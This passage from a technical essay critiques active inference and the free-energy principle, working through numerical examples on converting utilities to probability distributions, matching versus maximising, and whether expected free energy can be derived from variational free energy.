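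A better reply to Byrnes would be that an agent doesn't always have to learn its actions by reinforcement. It can use ordinary prediction errors to learn a good model of what each action leads to, then choose what to do by comparing plans. Simple movements may need even less. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that confident predictions about the body's position are especially suited to producing movement. If a person predicts that his hand is ten centimetres higher than it is, the error has a direction, and reflexes could use it to lift the hand.

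The reply has limits, though. The driver's model improves only for the roads he takes, so he still has to decide when to try an unfamiliar one, a decision that someone watching a ball fall doesn't face. A reflex can lift the hand to the predicted position, but making that prediction requires information about where the pizza is.

### Wishful thinking

In his discussion with Beck, Byrnes raised a practical worry about merging beliefs and desires. He wanted to know how to build a learning machine that isn't prone to wishful thinking, or at least no more prone to it than people are. People do fool themselves, but he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a giant wad of cash.

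He thinks the human brain manages this by updating the two differently. Sensory prediction errors correct its model of the world, whether or not the result is pleasant, while a separate system learns to estimate reward. In his view, writers on the free-energy principle make the problem much worse by putting plans, desires and beliefs into one framework, which is so confusing that they don't notice. One of the first books he read on the subject was *Surfing Uncertainty*, by the philosopher Andy Clark, and he thinks much of his later progress consisted of unlearning it.

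His wallet illustrates the problem. Suppose the realistic probability that it holds a wad of cash is 0.01. The wallet looks flat, which has a probability of 0.2 if the cash is there and 0.95 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cash falls to 0.002. If he starts with a hopeful prior of 0.9 instead, the same flat wallet lowers it only to 0.65, so he may well offer to pay for dinner.

Van de Cruys and colleagues come close to recommending this. They write that an agent's beliefs after seeing the evidence are the best mixture of "prior optimism and sensory evidence". They want the optimism to be realistic, and they say repeated disappointment reduces it. They also see benefits in optimism, citing work that associates clinical depression with greater realism and weaker motivation, and the philosopher William James's observation that people often have to adopt a belief before they can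 find out whether it is true.

James's point holds for beliefs about what one can achieve by trying. A climber who is confident of making a jump may jump better. But confidence doesn't change how much money is in a wallet, so an agent needs some way to be hopeful about its own efforts while staying accurate about facts that hope can't affect. People's tendency to optimism is also awkward evidence for the claim that desires are beliefs, because it suggests that wanting something can distort what a person believes. That distortion is easiest to describe if wanting and believing are different things.

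Algorithm A can produce the same mistake. Suppose a commuter has two roads to work and no initial leaning towards either. The motorway gets him there on time only when it is clear, which happens three days in ten, and the back road gets him there on time two days in ten. He assumes that he has arrived on time and infers how he did it. The probability that he took the motorway rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which correctly favours the better road. But the probability that the motorway is clear also rises, from 0.3 to 0.72, which is wishful thinking. He should choose the motorway but still expect to be late. Christiano's claim that A is equivalent to ordinary planning therefore holds only if the designer lets the goal influence beliefs about the commuter's actions but not beliefs about the traffic.

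## Can a probability distribution stand in for a utility function?

Around the time of his essay, Alexander wrote on Tumblr that he did not understand how a probability distribution could amount to a goal. He asked which distribution means "maximise paperclips". He suggested that a world full of paperclips might get 100% and a world with none 0%, but asked what probability worlds with 5, 10 or 200 should get. Readers can check the answers with short calculations, so they have to take less on trust here than in most of the dispute.

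### Turning paperclips into probabilities

Paul Christiano thought the question was easy. A utility function gives each possible world w a number, U(w), for how much the agent wants it. The corresponding distribution is

P(w) = exp(U(w)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In his example, each extra paperclip makes a world 10% more likely. A world with ten paperclips is then 1.6 times as probable as a world with five, and a world with 200 is about 73 million times as probable as a world with ten. An agent that wanted paperclips more badly might double the probability with each one.

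"Probable" does not mean that the agent forecasts these worlds. It uses the numbers to score plans, by averaging ln P(w) over the worlds that a plan might lead to. Since ln P(w) is U(w) − ln Z, the score is

E[ln P(w)] = E[U(w)] − ln Z

and because ln Z is the same for every plan, the plan with the highest score is also the plan with the highest expected utility.

Alexander's suggestion fails because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If only the best world has a positive probability, every plan with any chance of falling short scores minus infinity, so the agent can't rank a plan that will probably make 200 paperclips above one that will make none.

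### What the translation needs

The formula works only if Z is finite. If there is no limit on the number of paperclips, Z under the 10% rule is the sum 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + …, which grows without bound, so no such distribution exists.

Sennesh said that the translation works for any bounded utility function, but a bound is neither sufficient nor necessary. If there are infinitely many possible worlds, all with utilities between 0 and 1, each adds at least 1 to Z, so the sum diverges. An agent that loses one unit of utility for every paperclip has an unbounded utility function, yet its sum converges to 1.58. Modellers usually avoid the problem by allowing only a finite list of worlds. They could also multiply a reference distribution by exp(U). A bound would then be enough, but they would have to divide the reference out again when scoring plans.

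The formula also depends on the scale of the utilities, which utility theory leaves arbitrary. In the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes none of the agent's choices. A commenter who replied to Christiano pointed out that this multiplication does change P.

In another commenter's example, X has a utility of 200, Y 150 and Z 24. Putting these numbers straight into the formula gives X practically all the probability, but dividing them by 100 first gives X 56%, Y 34% and Z 10%. People call the divisor the temperature because physicists use the same formula for the energies of molecules. A higher temperature makes the distribution flatter.

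An agent that maximises expected ln P chooses the same plan at every temperature. The temperature matters only if the agent also uses the distribution in some other way, as active inference agents do. Sennesh told jamii that once the modeller has specified how concentrated the goal distribution is, free-energy models offer a principled balance between exploring and exploiting, because they measure both in nats. But the temperature sets that concentration, so the modeller still has to choose the balance, and knowing how the agent ranks outcomes doesn't help in choosing it.

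### What the complete class theorem says

jamii had asked whether every set of prior preferences corresponds to a utility function. Sennesh answered that the two are isomorphic, meaning that one can translate in either direction without losing anything, and he cited the complete class theorem, which he said Friston always cites. At first he excluded only utility functions that grow faster than exponentially. He connected this limit with "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of his honesty outweighs everything else.

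A commenter doubted this, citing the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The prize is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite even though the prizes grow no faster than exponentially. The commenter also objected that a utility function doesn't specify how often one wants to see X. Sennesh then restated the claim for bounded functions and described the result as almost trivial.

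The statistician Abraham Wald proved early versions of the theorem in the 1940s, for decisions made without knowing the state of the world. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under certain conditions, every admissible rule is either one a Bayesian would choose given some prior over the states or a limit of such rules. The theorem derives this prior only after someone has specified how bad each mistake is.

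Suppose a woman always carries an umbrella, and she considers a soaking five times as bad as carrying the umbrella needlessly. Her habit makes sense if she gives rain a probability above one in six. It would make equal sense if she thought the odds of rain were half as high but minded a soaking twice as much. Her choices depend only on the odds multiplied by the stakes, so an observer can describe a difference in what she cares about as a difference in what she believes.

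Probabilities can replace utilities in this sense, but the relationship is the reverse of what active inference needs. Someone who hates getting wet behaves like someone who thinks rain is likely, whereas active inference assigns a low probability to a hated outcome. The theorem therefore does not justify treating goals as prior preferences. Sennesh's practical recipe, the Boltzmann distribution, is the same as Christiano's formula and requires only the algebra above.

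### Maximising and matching

The commenter who raised the problem of scale also gave a counterexample with two states and two actions. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99, and action B leads there with probability 0.5. If state 0 has utility 1 and state 1 has utility 0, A is better.

The formula turns these utilities into probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Expected ln P is then −0.32 for A and −0.81 for B, so A scores higher by exactly the difference in expected utility. The commenter reported that B scores higher, but had instead averaged the logarithms of each action's outcome probabilities, weighted by P, which gives −1.25 for A and −0.69 for B. The commenter acknowledged that swapping the two distributions puts A ahead, but said that inference doesn't normally work that way.

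As a correction of Christiano this fails, because his average was over what the action leads to. As a warning about active inference it is right, though the reason is slightly different. The risk term of expected free energy works out as

KL[outcomes || P] = −E[ln P] − H(outcomes)

The extra term, H, is the entropy of the outcomes, and it lowers the risk of plans whose results are uncertain. H is 0.06 nats for A and 0.69 for B, which makes the risk 0.27 for A and 0.12 for B. The agent prefers lower risk, so it chooses B, the plan with even odds. Its target distribution puts 73% on state 0, and by this measure 50% is a closer match than 99%.

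A different temperature gives a different winner. The table adds a third action, which reaches state 0 for certain.

| Score | State 0 for certain | A (0.99) | B (0.5) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Certainty |
| Risk, utilities as given | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.12 | B |
| Risk, utilities × 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0007 | 1.81 | A |
| Risk, utilities × 10 | 0.00005 | 0.044 | 4.31 | Certainty |

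When the utilities are multiplied by 5, the agent behaves sensibly towards B but still prefers a 99% chance of what it wants to a guarantee of it. No utility function over the two states can reproduce this preference, because expected utility is an average and so a gamble is never worth more than its best prize. If the agent judged each offer separately, it would pay to exchange certain success for a gamble, and if it won, it would pay to gamble again.

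Another reader of the thread had raised the same difficulty without formulas: "If I value apples at 3 units and oranges at 1 unit ..." The reader wanted only apples, because they are better, and asked where the reasoning went wrong.

Sennesh replied with a lottery that pays either three apples or one orange, at even odds. The shopper can buy better odds of winning the apples, at 3 units per extra expected apple. Sennesh said that anyone who insisted on apples alone would pay more for them than they were worth, and he was right. Making the apples certain adds 1.5 expected apples, which cost 4.5 units, but it raises the lottery's value by only 4, from 5 to 9, because the shopper also gives up half an expected orange.

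But the reader's reasoning was sound. A sensible shopper would decline to pay, and would take the three apples if Sennesh offered the choice for free. His example shows that nobody should buy certainty at any price, but not that anyone wants oranges a quarter of the time. An agent with a preferred distribution of 75% apples and 25% oranges does want that, because a guaranteed apple has a risk of 0.29 nats and a random draw in those proportions has none.

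Sennesh also suggested reading the probabilities as uncertainty about what ought to happen. But someone who is 75% sure that apples are nicer should pick the apple every time. His other defence was that a physical agent always gives off waste heat, so it can never fully determine the future and has no use for goals that demand certainty. That might justify accepting a 99% chance of the better outcome instead of 100%, but not preferring a 50% chance to a 99% chance.

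Some goals are about proportions. A gardener may want three-quarters of her tulips to be red, and she can give that proportion a utility because it is itself the outcome. But a patient who gives survival a preferred probability of 0.731 does not want to die 27% of the time.

Christiano accepted the commenter's objection. He said that predicting behaviour requires both preferences and a temperature, and that this was what he had meant by distinguishing between wanting something a little and wanting it a lot. He also agreed that his formulation favoured actions that generate a lot of entropy, and proposed counting only the "causal entropy" of the agent's own actions, which he admitted was less elegant. He conceded more than he had to, because expected ln P has no entropy term, and the problem arises only when the agent minimises a divergence.

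### The same odds, different choices

Two years later, Gottwald and Braun (2020) raised the question in the academic literature. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, they asked whether an agent should match the desired distribution or only needs to reach outcomes that have a high desired probability. They found that an early version of active inference, from 2013, scored actions by the divergence alone, so its agents matched the desired distribution. Later versions add the ambiguity term.

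The ambiguity term sometimes fixes the problem, depending on when the random draw happens. Suppose the outcomes of A and B are drawn only after the agent has acted. Knowing the present state wouldn't help predict the result, so all the uncertainty counts as ambiguity. Adding the ambiguity to the risk gives 0.32 for A and 0.81 for B, which is exactly −E[ln P], and the agent chooses A. Now suppose someone has already made the draws and hidden the results for the agent to uncover. There is no ambiguity, so the scores go back to 0.27 and 0.12, and the agent chooses B because uncovering B's coin flip is more informative.

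A person who cared only about the prize would treat the two cases alike. Gottwald and Braun make the same point with a two-action example in which the preferred action changes even though the probabilities of the observations stay the same. An agent that values information for its own sake could defend its choice in the second case. But then the distribution P alone would not specify its goals, and anyone who reads P as a utility function will predict the wrong action.

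They contrast this with control as inference, an older method from machine learning. It gives each outcome a probability of "success" equal to exp(reward), then infers which action the agent probably took, given that it succeeded. Lowering the utilities by 1 ensures that no probability exceeds one. A then succeeds with a probability of 0.994 and B with 0.684, so the method favors A at any temperature.

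Even this isn't the same as maximising expected utility, because the method takes the exponential before averaging, which gives too much weight to high-utility outcomes. It would choose an even chance of utility 0 or 1.8 over a guaranteed 1, although the gamble's expected utility is only 0.9. The exponential formula accurately converts a utility function into a probability distribution, but the agent's choices depend on the procedure that uses that distribution.

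### When active inference maximises reward

The most exact answer from Friston's side is a set of proofs. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, with Friston among them, set preferences over states to

C(s) ∝ exp(β R(s))

where R is the reward and β is the inverse of the temperature. They prove that as β grows without limit, the actions that minimise expected free energy also maximise expected reward. The agent must already know the reward function and the probabilities with which its actions change the state. If it cannot observe the state directly, it must also infer it exactly.

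The table shows why the theorem relies on the limit. Entropy is bounded when there are finitely many states, so a large enough β always makes differences in expected reward outweigh it, but how large depends on the problem. With ten possible outcomes, entropy can differ between two plans by up to 2.30 nats. If the better plan's expected reward is only 0.01 higher, the modeller needs a β above 230 to be sure that the agent will choose it. At the limit, C becomes the distribution that Alexander guessed, with all the probability on the best worlds, and any plan that might fail has an infinite score. The theorem therefore describes how the agent chooses as β rises, not how an agent with that final distribution would choose.

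The standard active inference scheme is optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead, because it compares sequences of actions fixed in advance. Suppose a hiker wants to reach a hut before dark. She can take a road that gets her there in time on seven days out of ten, or a path that leads to a fork. Only one branch of the fork is open, each is equally likely to be the open one, and a sign at the fork shows which it is. The plans "fork, then left" and "fork, then right" each succeed half the time, so under the standard scheme she takes the road, even though she would always arrive in time if she took the path and followed the sign.

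In a newer scheme called sophisticated inference, the agent considers at each step what it would do after seeing what happens next. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this scheme is optimal over any finite number of steps, because it then matches backward induction, the textbook method of planning from the last decision to the first. They add that the published version doesn't generally infer hidden states exactly, so its performance in practice depends on its approximations.

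When several plans earn the same reward, the agent picks the one with the most entropy over future states. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open, and cite evidence that people do so. The description is misleading because they calculate the entropy for a fixed sequence of actions, so it measures uncertainty due to chance, not how many choices the agent still has. Someone who stakes her savings on a coin toss has a more uncertain future than someone who keeps them in the bank, but she doesn't have more options. Christiano's causal entropy is closer to a measure of open options because it counts the agent's own decisions.

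In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov made the stronger claim that active inference recovers reinforcement learning as a limiting case, but not the reverse. He reproduced a diagram from *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (Barp, Da Costa, França and colleagues, 2022). If an agent's observations do not fluctuate at random and its internal states follow their most probable course exactly, the ambiguity term vanishes. He wrote that this leaves maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent seeks both reward and entropy. Removing the entropy term as well leaves expected utility.

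He is right if reward may depend only on the state of the world, because no such reward reproduces an agent that prefers a gamble to getting its best prize for certain. But a designer could add the missing terms of expected free energy to the reward, just as one can add a bonus for exploring. Greater generality is also not an advantage in itself, because the behaviour that active inference allows and expected utility forbids includes the useless choice of B as well as curiosity, which is often useful.

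### What the change of notation buys

A commenter asked Leventov why a goal should not simply be a utility function. He answered that a utility function has to apply to something, and that an agent has only its observations. He argued that because real goals are almost never "sharp", the result is a probability distribution over future observations.

Neither step is convincing. A utility function needn't be sharp, since it can assign values such as 200, 150 and 24 to express different degrees of preference. It can also apply to states of the world instead of observations, as one of the 2018 commenters had said it should. The difference matters because a paperclip maximiser whose utility depended only on its observations would reach its goal if its counter broke and stuck at a million. Da Costa and colleagues themselves define preferences over states.

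Leventov's better reasons were practical. He thinks that beliefs about the future are easier to interpret than rewards, and that people can combine active inference models of small systems into models of larger ones, which he had not seen anyone do with reinforcement learning. Rewriting a utility function as a probability distribution doesn't establish either claim.

The notation makes it easy to use the same inference algorithms for perception and planning, though control as inference does this too. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, explains that control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and conditions it on success, whereas active inference builds the goal into the model and so mixes what the agent wants with what is true. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*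 (2026) still describes how reward enters the model as the main difference between the two approaches.

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Beck argued that reinforcement learning and active inference can express the same things, but that reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and active inference from the statistics of the agent's boundary. Starting from the statistics has some appeal for a biologist, who can count how often an animal does something but can't observe a reward function. However, she can't work out what the animal wants from the counts alone, as Schwarz's example of short-lived insects showed. An engineer who knows what a machine is for can write down its utility function directly. If she turns it into a distribution, she must also choose a temperature and make sure that the machine maximises instead of matching.

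## The derivation of expected free energy

Supporters of active inference use information gain to explain why an agent would leave the dark room, and they count it in the theory's favour that they did not have to add it separately. On their account, an agent that minimises free energy must also minimise expected free energy when it plans, so the principle that explains perception also explains curiosity. If that does not follow, expected free energy is one scoring rule among many, and modellers should use it only where it works well.

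Millidge and colleagues describe the usual argument as a reductio ad absurdum. According to the free-energy principle, everything about an organism, including whatever determines its plans, changes so as to minimise free energy. An organism that expected to choose plans with high free energy would not fit the principle, so it can only consistently believe that it will choose plans that keep free energy low.

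This argument has a gap even if one accepts every step. Variational free energy depends on an observation, and the observations that a plan leads to haven't happened yet, so the free energy of a plan has to be defined before an agent can minimise it. Researchers had assumed the definition was expected free energy, but when Millidge and colleagues tried to derive it, they got a different quantity.

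### Extending free energy to a plan

They wanted to keep two properties of variational free energy: lowering it improves the agent's beliefs, and it is never less than the surprise. The second property matters because the principle is about surprise, and a quantity without this bound could fall while surprise stayed the same.

For an observation that the agent has already made, variational free energy is

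F = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p(o,s)]

where the average runs over hidden states, and q(s|o) is what the agent believes after the observation. To extend this to a plan π, Millidge and colleagues keep both terms. They replace p with p̃, a version of the model that includes the agent's preferences, and they average over observations as well as states, because the agent can only predict what it will see:

FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

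They call this the free energy of the future. In the same notation, expected free energy is

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

The formulas differ only in their first term. The free energy of the future uses the agent's beliefs after the observation, and expected free energy uses its beliefs before it. Subtracting one from the other leaves

FEF(π) − G(π) = E[ln q(s|o) − ln q(s|π)]

The right-hand side is the information gain, the average change in belief that the observation brings. Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the exploratory term is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

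The free energy of the future also keeps the second property. If preferences over observations define p̃, it never falls below −E[ln p̃(o)], the surprise that the agent should expect under its preferences, and it equals that amount when inference is exact. Expected free energy is then lower by the information gain, so it sits below the expected surprise, and an agent can push it down without reducing the surprise at all. (If the agent's inference is poor enough, its errors can outweigh the information gain and put expected free energy above the surprise. Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare, since inference reduces the errors while the agent seeks out information.)

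A different way of splitting free energy explains why an agent might even avoid information. For the observer of the wet pavement, the minimum of 1.35 nats consists of 0.78 for how poorly her final beliefs predict a wet pavement and 0.57 for how far those beliefs have moved from her prior. Statisticians call the second part complexity, and it keeps her from changing her beliefs more than the evidence justifies. It can't make her avoid the evidence, because the pavement is already wet. But a planner can choose which evidence to get, and the same term, with the same sign, then counts against any plan that would change her mind. Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would pursue its goals while exploring as little as possible.

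### Looking or staying

Suppose two hidden states are equally likely. An agent can look and see one of two cues, each identifying a different state, or stay where it is and see a blank. It has no preference among the three outcomes, so p̃(o) is one-third for each.

The plans tie at 1.10 nats, or −ln(1/3), on preferences alone. Looking also brings an information gain of 0.69 nats, which lowers its expected free energy to 0.41. Staying remains at 1.10, so the agent looks.

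Calculating the free energy of the future also requires specifying how p̃(o,s) combines preferences with hidden states. One option is p̃(o)q(s|o), which combines the preferred distribution over observations with the hidden states the agent would infer from each observation. Another is p̃(o|s)q(s|π), in which the agent predicts hidden states without bias, but its likelihood is biased toward the observations it prefers in each state. The table assumes that this biased likelihood gives each outcome a probability of one-third in both states.

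| How p̃(o,s) is built | Score | Look | Stay | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred observations, inferred states | Free energy of the future | 1.10 | 1.10 | Either |
| Preferred observations, inferred states | Expected free energy | 0.41 | 1.10 | Look |
| Biased likelihood, predicted states | Free energy of the future | 1.79 | 1.10 | Stay |
| Biased likelihood, predicted states | Expected free energy | 1.10 | 1.10 | Either |

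With either construction, the two scores for looking differ by 0.69, as expected from the algebra. But the free energy of the future gives information no weight in one case and penalises it in the other. When Millidge and colleagues compare the two formulas, they use the biased likelihood for the free energy of the future and preferred observations for expected free energy. In this example, the scores are then 1.79 and 0.41. The gap is twice the information gain, and half of it comes from changing the model between the formulas.

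The complexity term doesn't always produce a net penalty, either. The first construction implies its own likelihood, in which each state produces its cue with probability 2/3 and a blank with probability 1/3. With that likelihood, looking scores 0.41 for fit and 0.69 for complexity. The total of 1.10 is the same as for staying, because the better fit exactly offsets the complexity.

So their statement that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration is too strong. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because extending free energy into the future gives the agent no reason to explore under either construction.

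### What the published derivations assume

Millidge and colleagues also examined attempts to derive expected free energy as a bound on surprise. One attempt follows the ordinary derivation but uses the agent's beliefs from before the observation instead of after it. This produces the right terms inside the average, but the average is wrong because it treats observations and hidden states as independent.

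This reverses the result. For a cue that is right nine times in ten, the information term lowers the score for looking by 0.37 nats if one averages over states and the cues they actually produce, but raises it by 0.51 nats if one draws states and cues separately. Assuming that observations are independent of hidden states would remove the discrepancy, but then the agent could learn nothing about those states from observations.

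Another attempted derivation assumes that the agent's beliefs are the same before and after the observation. The information gain is then zero, so the proof eliminates the term it was meant to explain. Thomas Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis has a better starting point, the KL divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it prefers. This divergence can't be negative, which gives a valid bound for the free energy of the future. But Parr also has to treat the beliefs before and after the observation as equal to get from there to expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues accept that this may be arguable in continuous time, once inference has settled, but not in discrete time.

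Millidge and colleagues also discuss a more practical defence. Once the agent knows the state, it learns nothing by looking again, and both plans score 1.10. Expected free energy then equals the expected surprise, and the agent may do better later because of what it learned. Millidge and colleagues don't dispute this, but they point out that it is also the standard justification for the exploration bonuses that expected free energy was meant to make unnecessary.

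There is also some doubt about which formula needs deriving. Champion, Grzes and Bowman (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, write that researchers justify expected free energy mostly by the "intuitive plausibility" of the ways of splitting it. They tried to recover four of these splits from a single starting definition. One definition yields all four, but nobody has justified it. Another has a known justification but yields only two, and the split into preference fit and information gain is not one of them.

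Suppose the agent in the example has preferences about hidden states instead of observations, and is indifferent between the two states. Whether it looks or stays, the states it predicts match the ones it prefers, so the risk is zero. Ambiguity is also zero, because the state determines the observation, whether that is a cue or a blank. Both plans score zero, so the agent no longer has the reason to look that it had when its preferences were about observations. Millidge and colleagues call the two versions mathematically equivalent, but add that behaviour may differ. The equivalence holds only if both versions describe the same joint distribution, which they don't here.

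### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues proposed a replacement with a confusingly similar name, the free energy of the expected future. They begin with the idea that an agent should act so that what it predicts resembles what it wants:

FEEF(π) = KL[q(o,s|π) || p̃(o,s)]

The agent has an accurate model, q, and a temporary copy, p̃, that it has biased towards its preferences. It forecasts with q. This is a sensible protection against wishful thinking, since an agent with only a biased model would have trouble predicting the results of its actions.

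Splitting this divergence produces an information gain with a minus sign, so nobody has to subtract it separately. Looking scores 0.41 and staying scores 1.10, the same as with expected free energy. Unlike expected free energy, the new quantity becomes variational free energy once the agent has made its observation, so one objective could serve for both perceiving and planning. Millidge and colleagues suggest that one could even argue that the free-energy principle requires their alternative.

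That last suggestion is weak, because the free energy of the future also reduces to variational free energy once the observation has been made. It differs from expected free energy by the entropy of the predicted observations, which is zero for an observation that has already happened. Since the two quantities differ only for future observations, the fact that they are equal in the present can't determine which one an agent should use to plan.

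A follow-up, *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021), traces exploration to this entropy. In its terms, an evidence objective rewards the agent for observations that have a high preferred probability. A divergence objective rewards it for matching the whole distribution of its observations to the preferred one, which means keeping a range of outcomes open. For looking, subtracting the entropy, 0.69, from the evidence score, 1.10, gives the divergence, 0.41. Most objectives in reinforcement learning derive from the evidence kind, which is why, according to the paper, they don't produce directed exploration. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, devotes a chapter to the same distinction.

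But observations can vary because they depend on something the agent doesn't know, or because they are noisy, and entropy counts both. In the example of the boiler with two gauges, expected free energy favours the working gauge, scoring it 0 and the broken one 0.69. Under the free energy of the expected future, both gauges score zero, because the broken one gets as much credit for its random readings as the working one gets for being informative. Millidge and colleagues noticed the extra term and described it as a further drive to explore, but an agent that doesn't care whether its gauge works is not exploring in any useful sense.

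If inference is exact, and p̃ combines preferred observations with inferred states, their alternative is the risk term alone. Like that term, it may lead the agent to choose even odds of getting what it wants over near certainty. That is fine when the designer wants the machine to match a distribution. Beck proposed minimising this quantity when he suggested, under Byrnes's post, that a cautious machine should reproduce the human distribution of actions and outcomes.

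### A fixed price for information

In expected free energy, one nat of information gain always offsets one nat of poorer preference fit. Suppose the agent who can look or stay now prefers the blank, with p̃ at 1/2 for the blank and 1/4 for each cue. The preference term is 1.39 nats for looking and 0.69 for staying. Subtracting the 0.69 nats of information gained by looking gives both plans a score of 0.69. This agent will therefore accept an outcome half as probable under its preferences to learn the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

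Sennesh counted this rate among the best things about free-energy models, and thought it should make an empirical test possible. One can see how. Suppose a person sees a cue that is random, and so uninformative, whenever she looks. With the same preferences, looking scores 1.39 and staying 0.69. Since the agent gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G), she should stay two times in three. If the experimenter then makes the cue informative without telling her more than that, she should start looking half the time. The first result reveals her preferences, and the second tests the price of information. (Modellers who add a parameter for how consistently people pick the better plan would need to try several amounts of information.)

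A testable rate isn't necessarily a justified one, though. That information and preference share a unit doesn't settle how much of one is worth how much of the other, any more than a mile uphill must tire a walker as much as a mile downhill. One could just as well define

G_w(π) = FEF(π) − w × information gain

and choose any weight w. In the example with the preferred blank, staying scores 0.69 whatever the weight. Looking scores 1.04 if w is one-half and zero if w is 2, so the agent stays in the first case and looks in the second. If minimising free energy implied expected free energy, w would have to be 1. Without that derivation, w is a setting for the modeller to choose, like the size of an exploration bonus.

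Giving each nat of information a fixed value also ignores what the information is for, as in the example of the middle letter of the Bible. Suppose a traveller doesn't know which of two equally likely platforms her train leaves from, or whether a coin in a stranger's pocket is heads up or tails up. Learning either would give her 0.69 nats of information. If catching the train is worth 4 units of utility to her and she has time to try only one platform, a sign that names the platform raises her expected utility from 2 to 4, so reading it is worth 2 units. If catching the train is worth only 0.4 units, reading the sign is worth 0.2. Learning about the coin is worth nothing to her in either case.

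An ordinary planner that thinks ahead gets all three answers without an information term, as the hiker does when she follows the sign at the fork. Millidge and colleagues similarly think that, in a principled solution, the value of exploring should come from maximising reward under uncertainty, but only if the model links several time steps and includes how the agent learns. Their derivations treat each time step separately, and they leave this problem to future work.

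A creature that can't calculate what it will need to know may still benefit from curiosity about coins. A fixed bonus for information could be a good rule of thumb, and evolution might well have produced one. But evolution would have set the size of the bonus by trial and error, so there would be no reason to expect a nat of information to count exactly as much as a nat of preference.

### Steady states and paths

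Friston and others have also argued for expected free energy from physics. They begin with a steady state, a distribution over states that stays the same while the system keeps moving, and identify the agent's preferences with that distribution. Millidge and colleagues say in a footnote that this argument derives expected free energy as a special case of a quantity called a Gibbs free energy, so one would then have to explain why an agent should minimise that quantity.

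A simple version of the argument works better than one might expect. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between looking and staying, with a new hidden state each time, and its steady state contains each of the three outcomes a third of the time. To stay in that distribution, it has to look two-thirds of the time. Expected free energy gives exactly this frequency, because looking scores 0.41 and staying scores 1.10, so exp(−G) makes looking twice as probable as staying. If the blank makes up half the steady state instead, the scores tie and the agent looks half the time, which is again the correct frequency. In both cases, a weight of 1 on information keeps the agent in its steady state.

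But this doesn't depend on the agent learning anything. If the cues are random, the agent still has to look two times in three to see each outcome equally often. Expected free energy is then 1.10 for both plans, so the agent looks only half the time and drifts out of its steady state. The risk term alone still gives looking a score of 0.41, which keeps the frequencies right. So in this example, a steady state over observations supports the free energy of the expected future, but not the ambiguity term that makes an agent prefer working gauges to broken ones.

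Friston's later work describes whole paths through time and does not require a steady state. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov calls this shift significant and warns that judging the principle by work from before 2022 may be unfair. Millidge and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that their conclusions might differ in continuous time.

But Leventov doesn't think the path version supplies the beliefs about the future that planning needs. As he reads it, the path of a system's internal states encodes beliefs only about external events over the same period. He says much of the literature "papers over" this transition, though he wonders whether his doubts come from a faulty intuition.

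Champion and colleagues discuss a unification of the formulas that does appeal to the free-energy principle, but it applies to systems without random fluctuations. Neurons fire noisily, so this is an idealisation for brains, and a proof for the idealised case does not show how closely a real animal would follow it.

None of Byrnes's eight complaints is about this derivation. He did remark, in the discussion under his post, that writers on the principle often add assumptions to it without making that clear, and the step to expected free energy is a good example. The detailed objection came from people who were building active inference agents. Millidge writes in *A Retrospective on Active Inference* that one of the two main aims of his research was to find the source of the supposed exploration benefits, and that his results led him to see the theory quite differently from many in the field.

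### Bounding the risk instead

In 2019 Parr and Friston proposed yet another quantity, generalised free energy, which treats future observations as hidden variables and covers inference and planning with one formula:

GFE = E[ln q(o) + ln q(s) − ln p̃(o,s)]

The agent has a single model, which multiplies an ordinary likelihood and prior by an extra factor for preferences. Averaging over states and the observations they produce, and leaving out a constant, gives a score of 0.41 for looking and 1.10 for staying.

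The information gain appears because the first two terms are computed as if observations and states were unrelated, while the average is taken over related pairs. If the average also drew them separately, half the pairs would combine a cue with the wrong state, which the model rules out, and the score for looking would be infinite. Gottwald and Braun object that minimising this functional is not Bayesian inference. They add that normalising the model and applying ordinary variational free energy to it leaves the agent's prior over its actions unchanged.

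*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) offers a better defence in an appendix. It proves that generalised free energy is never smaller than risk, for models in which plans lead to states with precise likelihoods, meaning states that produce predictable observations. Expected free energy then follows as a corollary. This answers part of the objection, because it makes expected free energy an upper bound on risk. For the broken gauge, risk is zero and expected free energy is 0.69, with the difference being the ambiguity.

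However, the bound is on risk rather than surprise, so minimising risk still needs a justification. The appendix calls this quantity "Bayesian risk" and appeals to Bayesian decision theory, where the phrase normally means expected loss. Risk here is a divergence from preferences, which is a different quantity. An agent that minimises expected loss never gives up near certainty of a better outcome for even odds. The agent prefers the working gauge only because the bound isn't tight, since an agent that minimised risk itself would be indifferent.

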